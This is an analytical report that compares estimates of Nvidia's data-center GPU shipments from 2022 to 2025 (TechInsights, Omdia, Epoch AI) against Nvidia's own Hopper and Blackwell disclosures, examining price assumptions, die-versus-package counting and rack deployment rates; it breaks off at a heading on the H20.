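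Press coverage got some of the details wrong. eTeknix's *Nvidia Ships Nearly 4 Million Data-Center GPUs in 2023* says that AMD shipped about 500,000, which cannot be right if Nvidia's competitors shipped only 90,000 between them. A commenter in the forum thread *NVIDIA discussion [2024]* (2024) pointed out that the figures should be 50,000 for AMD and 40,000 for Intel, which add up to 90,000.

The revenue that eTeknix gives with the count, $36.2 billion for Nvidia's data-center GPUs in 2023, is better supported. Nvidia's Compute revenue for fiscal 2024 was $38.9 billion. Replacing January 2024 with January 2023 gives about $35 billion for the calendar year, within 4% of TechInsights' figure. Omdia's estimate for the same year was $34 billion, according to TechPowerUp. Data Center Dynamics quotes $60.9 billion next to the count, but that is the whole company's revenue, including gaming.

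Dividing $36.2 billion in revenue by TechInsights' count of 3.76 million gives about $9,600 per GPU. That is less than the $10,000 that a standalone A100 cost, although the more expensive H100 was Nvidia's main product that year. Epoch AI's table lists 1.29 million chips for 2023, about a third of TechInsights' count, although the two revenue figures are nearly the same.

### Lower-end data-center cards

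The most likely explanation is that TechInsights counted every GPU Nvidia sold for data centers. Epoch AI tracks only flagship chips and rounds sales of the others down to zero. Nvidia's cheaper server cards include the T4 and L4, which are small, low-power cards used to run trained models and process video, and the larger L40. In the second half of 2023, Nvidia was promoting the L40S, a version of the L40, as its main mid-tier product, according to an analysis by the research firm TrendForce published on TechPowerUp.

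The figures for 2022 support this explanation. TechInsights' growth rate implies about 2.65 million Nvidia GPUs that year, and eTeknix gives revenue of $10.9 billion, or about $4,100 per GPU. Nvidia sold hardly any H100s in 2022, and its flagship A100 cost at least $10,000, so most of the GPUs in the count must have been much cheaper.

The number of cheap cards implied by the 2023 count depends on their assumed price. At Epoch AI's central prices, the flagship chips in its table average about $26,500. The next table holds TechInsights' total and revenue fixed, prices the flagship chips at that average, and uses three illustrative prices for everything else.

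| Average price of other cards | Flagship chips | Other cards | Revenue from other cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.27 million | 2.49 million | $2.5B |
| $2,500 | 1.12 million | 2.64 million | $6.6B |
| $5,000 | 0.81 million | 2.95 million | $14.8B |

In every row, cheap cards make up roughly two-thirds or more of the units. The first row nearly reproduces Epoch AI's flagship count, but $1,000 seems low for an average price that includes the L40. The third row would mean that cheap cards brought in 41% of Nvidia's GPU revenue, which is hard to reconcile with how much Nvidia talked about the H100 in its earnings commentary. Something near the second row seems most plausible, though the published figures can't confirm it.

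If the second row is right, Epoch AI's count of flagship chips for 2023 is about 15% too high, because its model converts revenue from cheap cards into H100s. Epoch AI acknowledges this possibility and cites one analyst's forecast that the L40 alone would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. Converting $2.5 billion of L40 revenue at Epoch AI's central H100 price would add about 80,000 H100s that Nvidia never sold, or 9% of the H100s in Epoch AI's table for that year. Leaving out the cheap cards also makes the count of all data-center GPUs far too low. At an illustrative $8,000 each, $2.5 billion of L40s would be more than 300,000 cards.

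Studies from the same firm can also define the market differently. TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024) puts the 2023 market at $17.7 billion and Nvidia's share at 65%, or about $11.5 billion. That is less than a third of the $36.2 billion in its GPU study. Intel has 22% of the smaller market, while Intel and AMD together have about 2% in the GPU study. The two studies must define their markets very differently, and dividing the $11.5 billion by the GPU study's unit count would give a price of only about $3,000 per chip.

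### What a tracker's count is evidence of

The forum commenter who corrected the AMD and Intel figures suspected that TechInsights had calculated its count by dividing public revenue by estimated prices. In the same research, TechInsights did estimate Google's revenue from its in-house chips, which Google does not sell, partly by assigning them what CRN calls a "fair market price." But dividing Nvidia's revenue by the price of an A100 or H100 could not have produced TechInsights' count of 3.76 million. If TechInsights did start from revenue, it must also have estimated a product mix that included the cheap cards, and that estimate would be the new information in its count.

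Omdia's count also fits Nvidia's revenue partly because its analysts knew the revenue, so the agreement shows only that they had a reasonable price in mind. If hardware made up 97% of Compute revenue and about a fifth of the chips were A100s and A800s at $12,200, Omdia's count of 500,000 chips implies an average price of about $26,000 for the H100 and H800. This is just below the range of $27,000 to $35,000 that Epoch AI later adopted for 2023, and close to the $25,000 average that Nvidia's chief executive has since disclosed for the whole generation. Omdia's count may well be more accurate than Epoch AI's model for this quarter.

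Averaging Omdia's count with Epoch AI's would therefore help less than it seems. If each count were accurate to within a factor of 1.2 and their errors were independent, the average would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.14, but if both relied on the same revenue and the same few press reports of H100 prices, the average would be no more accurate than either count. Omdia's data on server shipments might make its count partly independent, but outsiders do not know how much weight Omdia gave them.

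Trackers that count servers depend less on Nvidia's revenue, but they have to assume how many chips each server holds to estimate chip shipments. TrendForce (2023) projected shipments of about 1.18 million AI servers that year. If each held eight chips, the standard number in an H100 server, the total would be 9.4 million chips. TechInsights' counts for Nvidia, Google and everyone else add up to only 6.3 million accelerators, so many of TrendForce's servers must have held fewer than eight. Server definitions also differ between trackers. The research firm IDC, for example, classes a server as non-accelerated if the customer adds the accelerator after buying it (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

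Server prices can also change too fast for last year's figure to be usable. In IDC's September 2026 update, Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) report that the average price of a GPU server rose by 43.6% in a year, from about $118,600 to $170,200, while unit shipments fell by 10.8%. Revenue therefore rose by about 28%, and an analyst who divided it by the previous year's price would have wrongly concluded that shipments also rose by 28%.

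## Nvidia's Hopper chips: an estimate of 4.3 million against a disclosed 4 million

In October 2025 Nvidia said it had sold 4 million H100 and H200 chips, the main chips of its Hopper generation, outside China for $100 billion. Epoch AI's revenue model puts the number at 4.3 million. The model's price and revenue assumptions match Nvidia's figures less closely than its chip count does.

### Reported prices

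Nvidia probably hasn't published a list price for a flagship AI chip since the A100, so the evidence on H100 prices comes from analysts and the press. Epoch AI collected reports from SemiAnalysis, CNBC and the Financial Times, and some public price listings for whole servers.

| Date | Source | Price per GPU | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | SemiAnalysis | $24,000 | The GPUs in an eight-GPU server |
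| May 2023 | SemiAnalysis | $34,000 | The whole server |
| March 2024 | CNBC, citing analysts | $25,000 to $40,000 | Not stated |
| 2024 | SemiAnalysis | $24,000 | Average for the H100, and also for the H200 |
| September 2024 | Financial Times, quoting SemiAnalysis | $20,000 to $23,000 | H100s after a price cut |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | $23,700 | A whole H100 server bought by a hyperscaler |
| Various | Public listings | about $35,000 | Whole H100 servers |

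Epoch AI sees a relative consensus that H100s cost in the low to mid $20,000s by 2024 and 2025. But all the reports in that range, including the one in the Financial Times, come from SemiAnalysis, so they are not four independent sources. The two other sources give higher prices, but neither is a good guide to what large buyers paid per chip, because CNBC did not say whether its range was for chips or servers, and the other source gives a list price, which large buyers rarely pay.

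The price in 2023 is the least certain, because H100s were scarce. Epoch AI found no other report of anyone paying $24,000 in the middle of that year, and it suspects that the price may have been available only to customers who bought the whole server. It settled on these ranges for the H100 and H200 together:

| Year | Range | Central price |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $27,000 to $35,000 | $29,600 |
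| 2023 | $27,000 to $35,000 | $30,700 |
| 2024 | $25,000 to $32,000 | $28,200 |
| 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 | $25,600 |

(The central price for 2022 doesn't fit its range. It is the geometric mean of $25,000 and $35,000, so it may be left over from an earlier version. Nvidia sold so few H100s that year that it hardly matters.)

The price ranges for 2024 and 2025 are higher than most reported prices for those years. Epoch AI bases the higher ranges on Nvidia's revenue from server parts, the more expensive H200, and Nvidia's own disclosure.

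### Server parts and the H200's memory

In SemiAnalysis's 2023 breakdown, the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and the whole server about $270,000, or 38% more. If Nvidia had sold every H100 in such a server, dividing its revenue by the price of the GPU alone would overstate the number of GPUs sold by 38%.

The actual server premium is much smaller, because other companies build most of the servers. If Nvidia's own servers brought in 20% of the revenue, as the 2023 estimate above suggests, the average revenue per chip is the harmonic mean, 1 ÷ (0.2/$33,750 + 0.8/$24,375), or about $25,800, which is 6% above the bare-chip price. With a 40% share the premium would be about 12%, but a share above 20% is doubtful, according to the article that gave that figure, because the server makers who buy Nvidia's chips would have complained loudly. Some of the parts also count as networking,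 so the premium in Compute revenue would be smaller still.

The H200 is an H100 with more memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the extra 61 gigabytes cost Nvidia about $600 to $1,200. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is around 75%, so its prices are about four times its costs. At that margin, the extra memory would add $2,400 to $4,900 to the price, and Epoch AI uses about $4,000. This is only a guess at how Nvidia sets prices. SemiAnalysis listed the same $24,000 price for both chips, which Epoch AI interprets as rounding.

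Later H200 orders suggest a price somewhat above $24,000. Particle.news' *Nvidia's Rubin Enters Production as Backlog Tops $500 Billion* reports orders for more than 2 million chips worth about $54 billion, or roughly $27,000 each. But these sales were not yet complete, and Nvidia was then preparing to resume sales to China, where customers may have paid a different price.

Nvidia has never said how many of its Hopper chips were H200s. At least one analyst expected them to be the majority from the second half of 2024. If half of the Hopper chips sold from early 2024 onward were H200s, and each sold for $4,000 more than the others, the average price would rise by $2,000.

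### What Nvidia disclosed

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed the figure of 4 million in a speech in Washington on October 28, 2025. The transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025) quotes him as saying "Hopper, in its entire life, 4,000,000 GPUs". TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) repeats the number, while CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) obviously misreports it as "four billion".

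Huang did not mention the $100 billion when he gave the count. It apparently comes from the chart he was showing, which set Hopper's lifetime, labeled 2023 to 2025, beside a forecast of $500 billion for Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. CRN reports the $100 billion as revenue from Hopper shipments between 2023 and 2025, and Morningstar's *Nvidia*, a note to investors, gives the same amount and period. (The chart counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs, which the next section explains. A Hopper chip has only one die, so its count doesn't have this problem.)

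Huang was slightly unclear about which countries his totals cover. He first said that they left out China and Asia, then that they left out China. Epoch AI assumes that only China is missing. This is probably right, because on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) three weeks later, the finance chief gave the same half-trillion-dollar outlook for Blackwell and Rubin without excluding the rest of Asia. If Huang's Hopper total did leave out the rest of Asia, the worldwide number would be higher than 4 million, and Epoch AI's estimate could be too low instead of too high.

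The exact cutoff date matters less, because Hopper sales had nearly stopped. Nvidia reported about $2 billion of Hopper revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025. At Epoch AI's central price for that year, that revenue equals about 78,000 chips, or 2% of the total.

### What rounding allows

Dividing $100 billion by 4 million gives an average price of $25,000, but both figures look rounded. If Nvidia rounded the count to the nearest million and the revenue to the nearest $10 billion, it sold between 3.5 and 4.5 million chips for between $95 billion and $105 billion. The average price could then be anywhere from about $21,000 ($95 billion ÷ 4.5 million) to $30,000 ($105 billion ÷ 3.5 million). Most of the reported chip prices fall within this range, so the disclosed figures rule out few of them.

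Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million is 7.5% above the 4 million Nvidia disclosed. The estimate is 23% too high if the true number was 3.5 million, and 4% too low if it was 4.5 million. Epoch AI says of the Blackwell figure that the head of a listed company would more likely round sales down than up. If Huang rounded the Hopper figure down, the true number is between 4 and 5 million, and the estimate is between 7.5% too high and 14% too low.

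Nvidia had already published a partial count in the slides for a March 2025 speech by Huang, which show 1.3 million Hopper GPUs going to the four largest American cloud companies in 2024 (Nvidia, 2025). This is 48% of the roughly 2.7 million that Epoch AI estimates for that year, a plausible share since the five hyperscalers account for around half of Nvidia's data-center revenue. The check is loose, because any total from 2.4 to 3.3 million would fit if the four companies took between 40% and 55% of the chips.

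### The $126 billion puzzle

Epoch AI also calculated Hopper's revenue by multiplying each quarter's Compute revenue by the share it assigns to the H100 and H200. The total is about $126 billion, 26% more than Nvidia's $100 billion. Dividing it by 4.3 million chips gives $29,300 per chip, 17% more than Nvidia's average of $25,000. The chip count is only 7.5% too high because the higher price offsets most of the extra revenue. With the same revenue and Nvidia's average price, the model would have given 5 million chips.

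Epoch AI offers several explanations for the extra $26 billion. The amounts below are rough estimates of how much of it each could cover.

| Explanation | Possible amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia rounded to the nearest $10 billion | up to $5B |
| Nvidia left server parts out of its total | about $7B, at most $13B |
| The $126 billion includes L40s and other cheaper cards | $2B to $7B for 2023 |
| Some of the revenue belongs to the A100 or Blackwell | a few billion dollars |
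| The $126 billion includes software and cloud services | $1B to $5B |

**Server parts.** If Nvidia's own servers brought in 20% of the revenue and parts made up 28% of a server's price, parts account for 5.6% of the $126 billion, or about $7 billion. Epoch AI's upper limit of 10% would give $13 billion. Parts help explain the gap only if Nvidia left them out of its $100 billion, but Epoch AI thinks they arguably belong in a Hopper total.

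Epoch AI doubts that Nvidia sold close to $20 billion of L40s, a cheaper card, because one analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. But Nvidia also sold other cheaper cards, and in the most plausible of the scenarios based on TechInsights' count, all such cards together brought in $6.6 billion that year. Similar sales in 2024 would cover about half of the gap, but that is a guess.

A100s could explain the whole gap only if they had brought in another $26 billion, or two-thirds of Nvidia's Compute revenue for fiscal 2024, and Nvidia was by then describing A100 sales as declining. Blackwell can't explain the whole gap either. Epoch AI assigns the H100 and H200 only about $14 billion of revenue for February to October 2025, and moving all of it to Blackwell would close just over half of the gap. For the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia reported Blackwell revenue of $11 billion.

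Software and cloud services would have to make up a fifth of Hopper's revenue to close the gap, but Epoch AI assumes they make up 1% to 4%.

Several of these together could bring $126 billion down to about $105 billion, which would round to Nvidia's figure. More simply, Nvidia may have rounded to the nearest $100 billion, since the chart compared Hopper with a $500 billion forecast and a precise figure for Hopper hardly mattered. Rounding probably explains the largest part of the difference, but it makes the disclosed average price almost useless. Revenue of $126 billion from 4 million chips would mean $31,500 each, instead of $25,000.

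"2023-25" could also have meant Nvidia's fiscal years, which would end the period in January 2025 and remove about $14 billion. But Huang spoke of Hopper's entire life, and the accompanying forecast was for calendar years.

Networking revenue may make the gap larger. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's CEO "Misspoke" About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* that Nvidia clarified after the speech that the $500 billion includes networking products. If the $100 billion does too, the comparable figure from Epoch AI's model is about $145 billion, because data-center revenue was about 15% higher than Compute revenue in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Equivalently, removing networking from Nvidia's total leaves about $87 billion, or $21,700 per chip, which is in line with the price the Financial Times reported in September 2024.

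### The January 2026 correction

Epoch AI released its dataset on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Three weeks later, Epoch AI announced the coding error described earlier, which had made the model's prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Fixing it pushed the estimate for the H100 and H200 above Nvidia's count. Epoch AI then raised its intended prices slightly to compensate, which returned the total almost to its original value.

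The announcement does not give the earlier prices, but a rough reconstruction shows why they would have caused problems. The next table splits the $126 billion by period, removes 3% for software and cloud services, and divides the rest by two sets of prices. The first set is Epoch AI's current central prices. The second keeps Epoch AI's 2023 price but uses SemiAnalysis's $24,000 from February 2024 onward.

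| Period | Hopper hardware revenue | Chips at Epoch AI's prices | Chips at $24,000 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2024 | $33.5B | 1.09 million | 1.09 million |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $75.2B | 2.67 million | 3.13 million |
| February to October 2025 | $13.5B | 0.53 million | 0.56 million |
| Total | $122.2B | 4.3 million | 4.8 million |

The first set reproduces Epoch AI's published total. The second gives 4.8 million, which Nvidia would have rounded to 5 million. With this revenue, the count rounds to 4 million only if the average price over the whole period is at least $27,000.

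Some reasons to raise the prices had nothing to do with the disclosure. Adding 6% for server parts raises the price from $24,000 to $25,400, and if half of the chips were H200s, the average rises to $27,400. Using that price from February 2024 onward gives 4.3 million chips. But knowing Nvidia's figure could have influenced these adjustments just as easily. A server share of 10% and an H200 premium of $2,000 would have been equally defensible, and someone who had not seen the figure might have chosen them. Together they would give about 4.5 million chips.

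### Fitting prices to a known count

For three weeks, Epoch AI's published count was close to Nvidia's even though the code was using the wrong prices, so a close match does not show that the assumed prices are correct. The size of the original error is unknown.

After the correction, the match is even weaker evidence, because Epoch AI chose its prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit the disclosure. An estimate of 4.3 million would have been good evidence for the prices if they had been set before anyone saw Nvidia's count, but a model adjusted afterward was likely to end up near 4 million anyway. Epoch AI describes its Nvidia estimates as "corroborated" by Nvidia's disclosures. For Hopper, it would be more accurate to say that the model was calibrated to them.

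Calibrating to Nvidia's figure is still useful because, even allowing for rounding, the figure gives the count to within about 13% either way, which is more precise than the price reports allow. Nvidia's 4 million is therefore the better figure for the total number of Hopper chips sold outside China, and the model is mainly useful for dividing that total by quarter.

The disclosure constrains only the total, not how sales were divided between periods. If the average price before February 2024 was $27,000 instead of $30,700, Nvidia would have sold about 150,000 more chips in that period. Raising the following year's average price from $28,200 to $29,900 would remove the same number, leaving the total at 4.3 million. A lifetime total is therefore little help in estimating how quickly companies acquired H100s in 2023.

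A fitted price can also hide an error in revenue. If $126 billion is too high, Epoch AI needs a price that is also too high to get the right Hopper total, and that price would cause errors in other estimates. For example, if a company is known to have spent $1 billion on Hopper chips, dividing by the model's average hardware price of $28,500 gives about 35,000 chips, while dividing by Nvidia's $25,000 gives 40,000.

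An older Epoch AI estimate provides some evidence that does not depend on the January adjustment. It covers sales only up to mid-2024, so it probably predates the disclosure. It used a price range of $20,000 to $40,000 for the H100, and the geometric mean of that range, $28,300, is almost the same as the current central price for 2024. The adjusted price is therefore in line with Epoch AI's earlier assumption, although the older range was wide enough to include almost any price in the reports.

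The best remaining test is Nvidia's Blackwell count, which comes from the same disclosure. Epoch AI did not adjust its prices to match that count, and its estimate is about 15% too low.

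## Nvidia's Blackwell chips: two dies in each package, and chips sold inside racks

In the October 2025 speech that gave the Hopper total, Jensen Huang also said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million for the same period. Most of the gap arises because Huang was counting dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, and each Blackwell chip has two. His figure therefore means 3 million chips, and Epoch AI's estimate is about 15% too low. The remaining gap probably comes mostly from the price, which is hard to estimate because customers buy most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, together with CPUs, networking and other parts.

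### Dies and packages

A Hopper chip contains one large die. A Blackwell chip contains two dies of about the same size, joined in a single package that customers buy and install as one chip. On stage, Huang counted each die as a GPU. He said each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package", according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October*, and Epoch AI points out that small print on his slide gave the same rule. But earlier in the speech he had described Nvidia's standard rack as holding 72 GPUs, which is a count of packages, whereas by the slide's rule it holds 144.

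The change of unit is easy to miss. According to the summary published with the transcript, Nvidia expected to ship 6 million "Blackwell units" in the first five quarters of production. The summary gives the wrong period and doesn't mention dies.

Given Nvidia's revenue, the 6 million can't be a count of packages. The revenue and the count cover nearly the same period, because the fiscal quarter ended on October 26, two days before the speech (Nvidia, 2025). The table shows Blackwell's revenue, reconstructed from Nvidia's quarterly statements.

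| Quarter ending | Blackwell revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $11.0B | Nvidia's figure |
| April 2025 | $23.8B | 70% of about $34B of Compute revenue |
| July 2025 | $27.8B | 17% growth on the previous quarter |
| October 2025 | $41.0B | $43B of Compute revenue, less $2B of Hopper |
| Total | $103.6B | |

Removing 3% for software and cloud services leaves about $100.5 billion. That would be $16,750 per package if Nvidia shipped 6 million packages, well below the price of an H100, and $33,500 if it shipped 3 million.

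Mistaking dies for packages doubles the chip count, which is a larger error than any plausible mistake in price would cause. Epoch AI's price ranges for Blackwell extend only about 13% either side of their centers, and even $22,800, the lowest price from any of its methods, would give 4.4 million chips. The mistake also doubles estimates of computing capacity. Each package is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 3 million packages equal 7.5 million H100s, but multiplying 6 million dies by 2.5 would give 15 million.

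### Nvidia's other Blackwell figures

Nvidia had started counting each die as a GPU by March 2025. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, called this the third rule of "Jensen math" and expected Nvidia to adopt it from Rubin onward, so that a Rubin rack with 72 packages would be called NVL144. But Nvidia's slides from the same event already counted Blackwell this way. They compared 1.3 million Hopper GPUs for the four largest American cloud companies in 2024 with 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs "so far", with a note that there are two GPUs per chip. Counted in packages, the Blackwell figure is 1.8 million, which is 1.4 times the Hopper figure instead of 2.8 times.

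In the same slides, Nvidia counts GPUs both by package and by die. It lists 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack, and elsewhere lists 85,000 "GPU dies" in 600 racks, or about 142 per rack.

The 3.6 million figure also counts orders, not shipments. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025) reports that Huang thought it understated demand because it left out Meta, smaller cloud companies and startups. Epoch AI's prices imply that Nvidia had shipped about 0.9 million Blackwell packages to all its customers by the end of April, half of the 1.8 million packages that the four large cloud companies had ordered.

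Nvidia's main public updates in 2026 are less useful for checking a count. Nvidia's *GTC 2026 news* (2026) gives Huang's new forecast in dollars, as at least $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) describes large customers as each deploying "hundreds and thousands" of Blackwell GPUs, which presumably means hundreds of thousands. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy 2 million more GPUs by mid-2028. Anyone using that number first has to establish whether it counts dies or packages, since 2 million dies would be at most 1 million packages.

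Dividing by two won't always give the number of packages, either. Patel and colleagues described plans for a single-die version of the B300 and for a later chip, Rubin Ultra, with four dies. If Nvidia's 6 million included any single-die Blackwells, the number of packages was above 3 million and Epoch AI's estimate was further off.

### From the price of a rack to revenue per chip

Nvidia combines two B200 chips and one of its Grace CPUs into a unit called a GB200, and its standard rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 36 of these units. The GB300 is the equivalent unit with the later B300 chip. Epoch AI considers these racks overwhelmingly the most popular way to buy Blackwell, so it starts its estimates mainly from rack prices.

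HSBC analysts estimated the price of a GB200 rack at $2.6 million, or about $36,000 per GPU. Other analysts put it at $3 million in mid-2024, before racks were widely available. SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million, depending on whether the buyer was a hyperscaler or a smaller cloud company. Nvidia came close to giving a price in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), when the finance chief, Colette Kress, used "a $3 million investment in GB200 infrastructure" to illustrate what a customer could earn, though she did not say that this bought one rack.

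Dividing a rack's price by 72 gives the model too high a price per package. As with Hopper servers, part of the price counts as networking revenue, and the companies that assemble many of the racks buy some ordinary parts from other suppliers.

Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in one 2025 quarter. Epoch AI uses that figure as a rough upper limit for networking's share of a rack, because it also includes equipment that connects racks to each other. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress put shipments of NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside a rack, at just over $1 billion for the quarter, or about 4% of Blackwell and NVLink revenue combined. Racks contain other networking parts too, so the right deduction is probably between 4% and 18%.

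Epoch AI gives no percentage for parts bought from other suppliers. The last column below uses an illustrative 10% of what remains after networking.

| Rack price | Per GPU | Less 18% for networking | Less 10% for other suppliers' parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6M | $36,100 | $29,600 | $26,600 |
| $3.0M | $41,700 | $34,200 | $30,800 |
| $3.2M | $44,400 | $36,400 | $32,800 |
| $3.5M | $48,600 | $39,900 | $35,900 |

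Epoch AI concluded that the rack prices suggest $35,000 to $40,000 of Compute revenue per GPU, and based its $33,000 to $42,000 range on that estimate. After the full networking deduction, SemiAnalysis's prices fall within the range, but HSBC's falls below it. Also deducting the cost of other suppliers' parts puts three of the four prices below the range.

There is less evidence for the GB300's price. HSBC put the rack at $3 million, 15% above its GB200 figure. Apple, which is not a large buyer of AI chips, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU. By the same reasoning as for the H200, the B300's extra 100 gigabytes or so of memory would add about $6,000 to its price. Epoch AI derived its premium of 10% to 20% and its price range of $38,000 to $49,000 from these figures.

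### Working up from production cost

Epoch AI also estimated the B200's price from the cost of its components and manufacturing, without using rack prices. That cost came to about $6,400, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. Price equals cost divided by one minus the gross margin, so margins of 75% to 80% imply a price of $25,000 to $32,000. Including the full cost range widens this to between $22,800 and $36,500.

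The estimated price is very sensitive to the margin. Raising the margin from 75% to 80% increases the price by a quarter at the same cost. Nvidia reports a margin only for the whole company, and Epoch AI gives this method less weight because it doesn't know the margin on the B200. Nvidia reported a company-wide margin of 73.4% for the October quarter, which would put the chip's price at about $24,000.

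That is the price of a bare chip, but Nvidia's Compute revenue also includes Grace CPUs and other boards and parts, so the cost method should give a figure somewhat below revenue per chip. HSBC's estimate for the GB200 unit, which includes the CPU, was $60,000 to $70,000, or $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. Huang said in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

### The 15% shortfall

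Rounding doesn't explain the difference between 2.54 million and 3 million. Epoch AI's estimate equals 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million, not 6 million. If he rounded to the nearest million, Nvidia had shipped at least 5.5 million dies, or 2.75 million packages, and the estimate is at least 8% too low. If he rounded down, as Epoch AI thinks more likely, it is at least 15% too low.

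Epoch AI lists several possible causes but does not try to determine which is right. Each can be tested with the revenue table above. Epoch AI assumes that the B300 brought in about half of Blackwell revenue in the July quarter, and Nvidia put the share at two-thirds in the October quarter. Using those shares and Epoch AI's central prices ($37,200 for a GB200 and $43,200 for a GB300), the table gives 2.55 million chips, almost exactly the published estimate. Each row below changes one assumption.

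| Assumption changed | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| None | 2.55 million |
| $5B of Hopper revenue belongs to Blackwell | 2.68 million |
| Every Blackwell sold at the GB200 price | 2.70 million |
| A quarter of revenue came from chips at $30,000 | 2.75 million |
| Both prices at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges | 2.89 million |
| Both prices 15% lower | 3.00 million |

**Wrong revenue shares for Hopper and Blackwell** could explain only part of the Blackwell shortfall. Assigning more revenue to Blackwell would improve both counts, since the Hopper count is slightly too high. But the shortfall is worth about $18 billion at Epoch AI's prices, more than all the revenue the model assigns to the H100 and H200 from February to October 2025. Nvidia's statements also leave little room to change these shares. Kress said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Compute revenue in the April quarter, and raising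 that to 75% would add only $1.7 billion to Blackwell's revenue.

Some customers bought cheaper chips, either B200s and B300s without the Grace CPU or the slower B100. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, these chips would have to make up more than half of Blackwell revenue for the count to reach 3 million. That seems unlikely given how popular the racks were, although a smaller share could explain part of the gap. The split between GB200 and GB300 matters even less, because the count would stay below 2.75 million even if Nvidia had sold no GB300s.

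The most likely main cause is that Epoch AI set its prices too high. Prices 7% lower would be enough to match Huang's count if he rounded to the nearest million. For the estimate to reach a full 3 million, the central prices would have to fall to about $31,700 for the GB200 and $36,700 for the GB300, just below the bottom of each range. The average revenue implied by Huang's count, $33,500, is within HSBC's estimate for the GB200 unit and a little above the main range from production cost. Epoch AI gave more weight to the rack prices and may have deducted too little for parts that Nvidia didn't sell.

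Another figure seems to point toward higher prices. On the November 2025 earnings call, an analyst recalled Nvidia saying that $150 billion of its $500 billion forecast for Blackwell and Rubin had already shipped, and Kress agreed. Divided by 3 million chips, that is $50,000 each. The forecast includes networking, but even with all of Nvidia's networking revenue from February to October 2025, the total in the revenue table is only about $124 billion, or $41,000 per chip. Someone may have calculated the $150 billion by proportion rather than from revenue. It is 30% of $500 billion, and Huang's 6 million GPUs are also 30% of the 20 million he forecast. Zuhair reported that Huang also mistakenly described the whole $500 billion as still to come when he was on stage, and that Nvidia's finance team had to correct him.

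Epoch AI had not fitted its prices to the disclosure, so a miss of this size supports the suspicion that the GB200 price range is too narrow for a 90% interval.

### Offsetting errors between generations

The Hopper estimate was about 300,000 chips (7.5%) too high and the Blackwell estimate about 460,000 (15%) too low. These errors partly cancel, so the combined estimate of 6.84 million chips is only 2% below Nvidia's figure of 7 million.

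Errors in dividing revenue between generations tend to cancel in the total chip count, because every dollar wrongly assigned to one generation is missing from the other. Moving $5 billion from Hopper to Blackwell removes about 190,000 Hoppers and adds about 120,000 Blackwells, which changes the total by only 1%. Errors in the two generations' prices need not offset each other; if Epoch AI had also set its Hopper prices too high, both counts would have been too low and the total would have been less accurate.

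The errors offset each other less in estimates of computing capacity, because each Blackwell left out has more capacity than each extra Hopper counted. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the estimates total 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% less than the 11.5 million from Nvidia's figures. The errors hardly offset each other in an estimate of purchases in late 2025, because Nvidia was selling few Hoppers by then.

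### Racks per week

Nvidia has also given a deployment rate, which can be used to check shipment estimates without assuming a price. In May 2025 Kress said that the largest cloud companies were, on average, "each deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks" a week, which she equated with 72,000 GPUs. She was counting each package as one GPU, since 1,000 racks hold 72,000 packages and 144,000 dies.

The word "each" must be a mistake. If four hyperscalers each installed 1,000 racks a week, they would take 3.7 million chips in a 13-week quarter, more than Nvidia shipped in all of Blackwell's first year. At $2 million to $3 million per rack, Nvidia would have received $104 billion to $156 billion, but its data-center revenue for the following quarter was $41 billion. CIO Dive reported 72,000 chips a week as the total for large cloud providers, and Epoch AI reads the figure the same way. In August, Kress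 said Nvidia's entire output was about 1,000 racks a week.

A combined rate of 1,000 racks a week comes to 936,000 chips a quarter and, by Epoch AI's calculation, $26 billion to $39 billion of revenue. The wide range makes this a weak test of price, but it does confirm that the count has the right order of magnitude. The next table provides a slightly sharper check by converting each quarter's revenue into the number of racks Nvidia would have sold per week if every Blackwell chip went into a rack.

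| Quarter ending | Racks per week at Epoch AI's prices | Racks per week at prices 15% lower |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 660 | 780 |
| July 2025 | 720 | 850 |
| October 2025 | 1,040 | 1,220 |

Both columns are below 1,000 for the July quarter. That is plausible, because Nvidia was converting production to the GB300 in late July and early August, and Kress said in late August that output was "back at full speed". She expected it to accelerate further during the October quarter. An average of 1,220 racks fits that forecast better than 1,040, which would have required almost no acceleration, so the check slightly supports the lower prices and a count nearer 3 million. The evidence is limited because racks leave the factory some time before customers have them running, and some Blackwell chips went into smaller servers.

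## Nvidia's H20: estimating how many chips went to China

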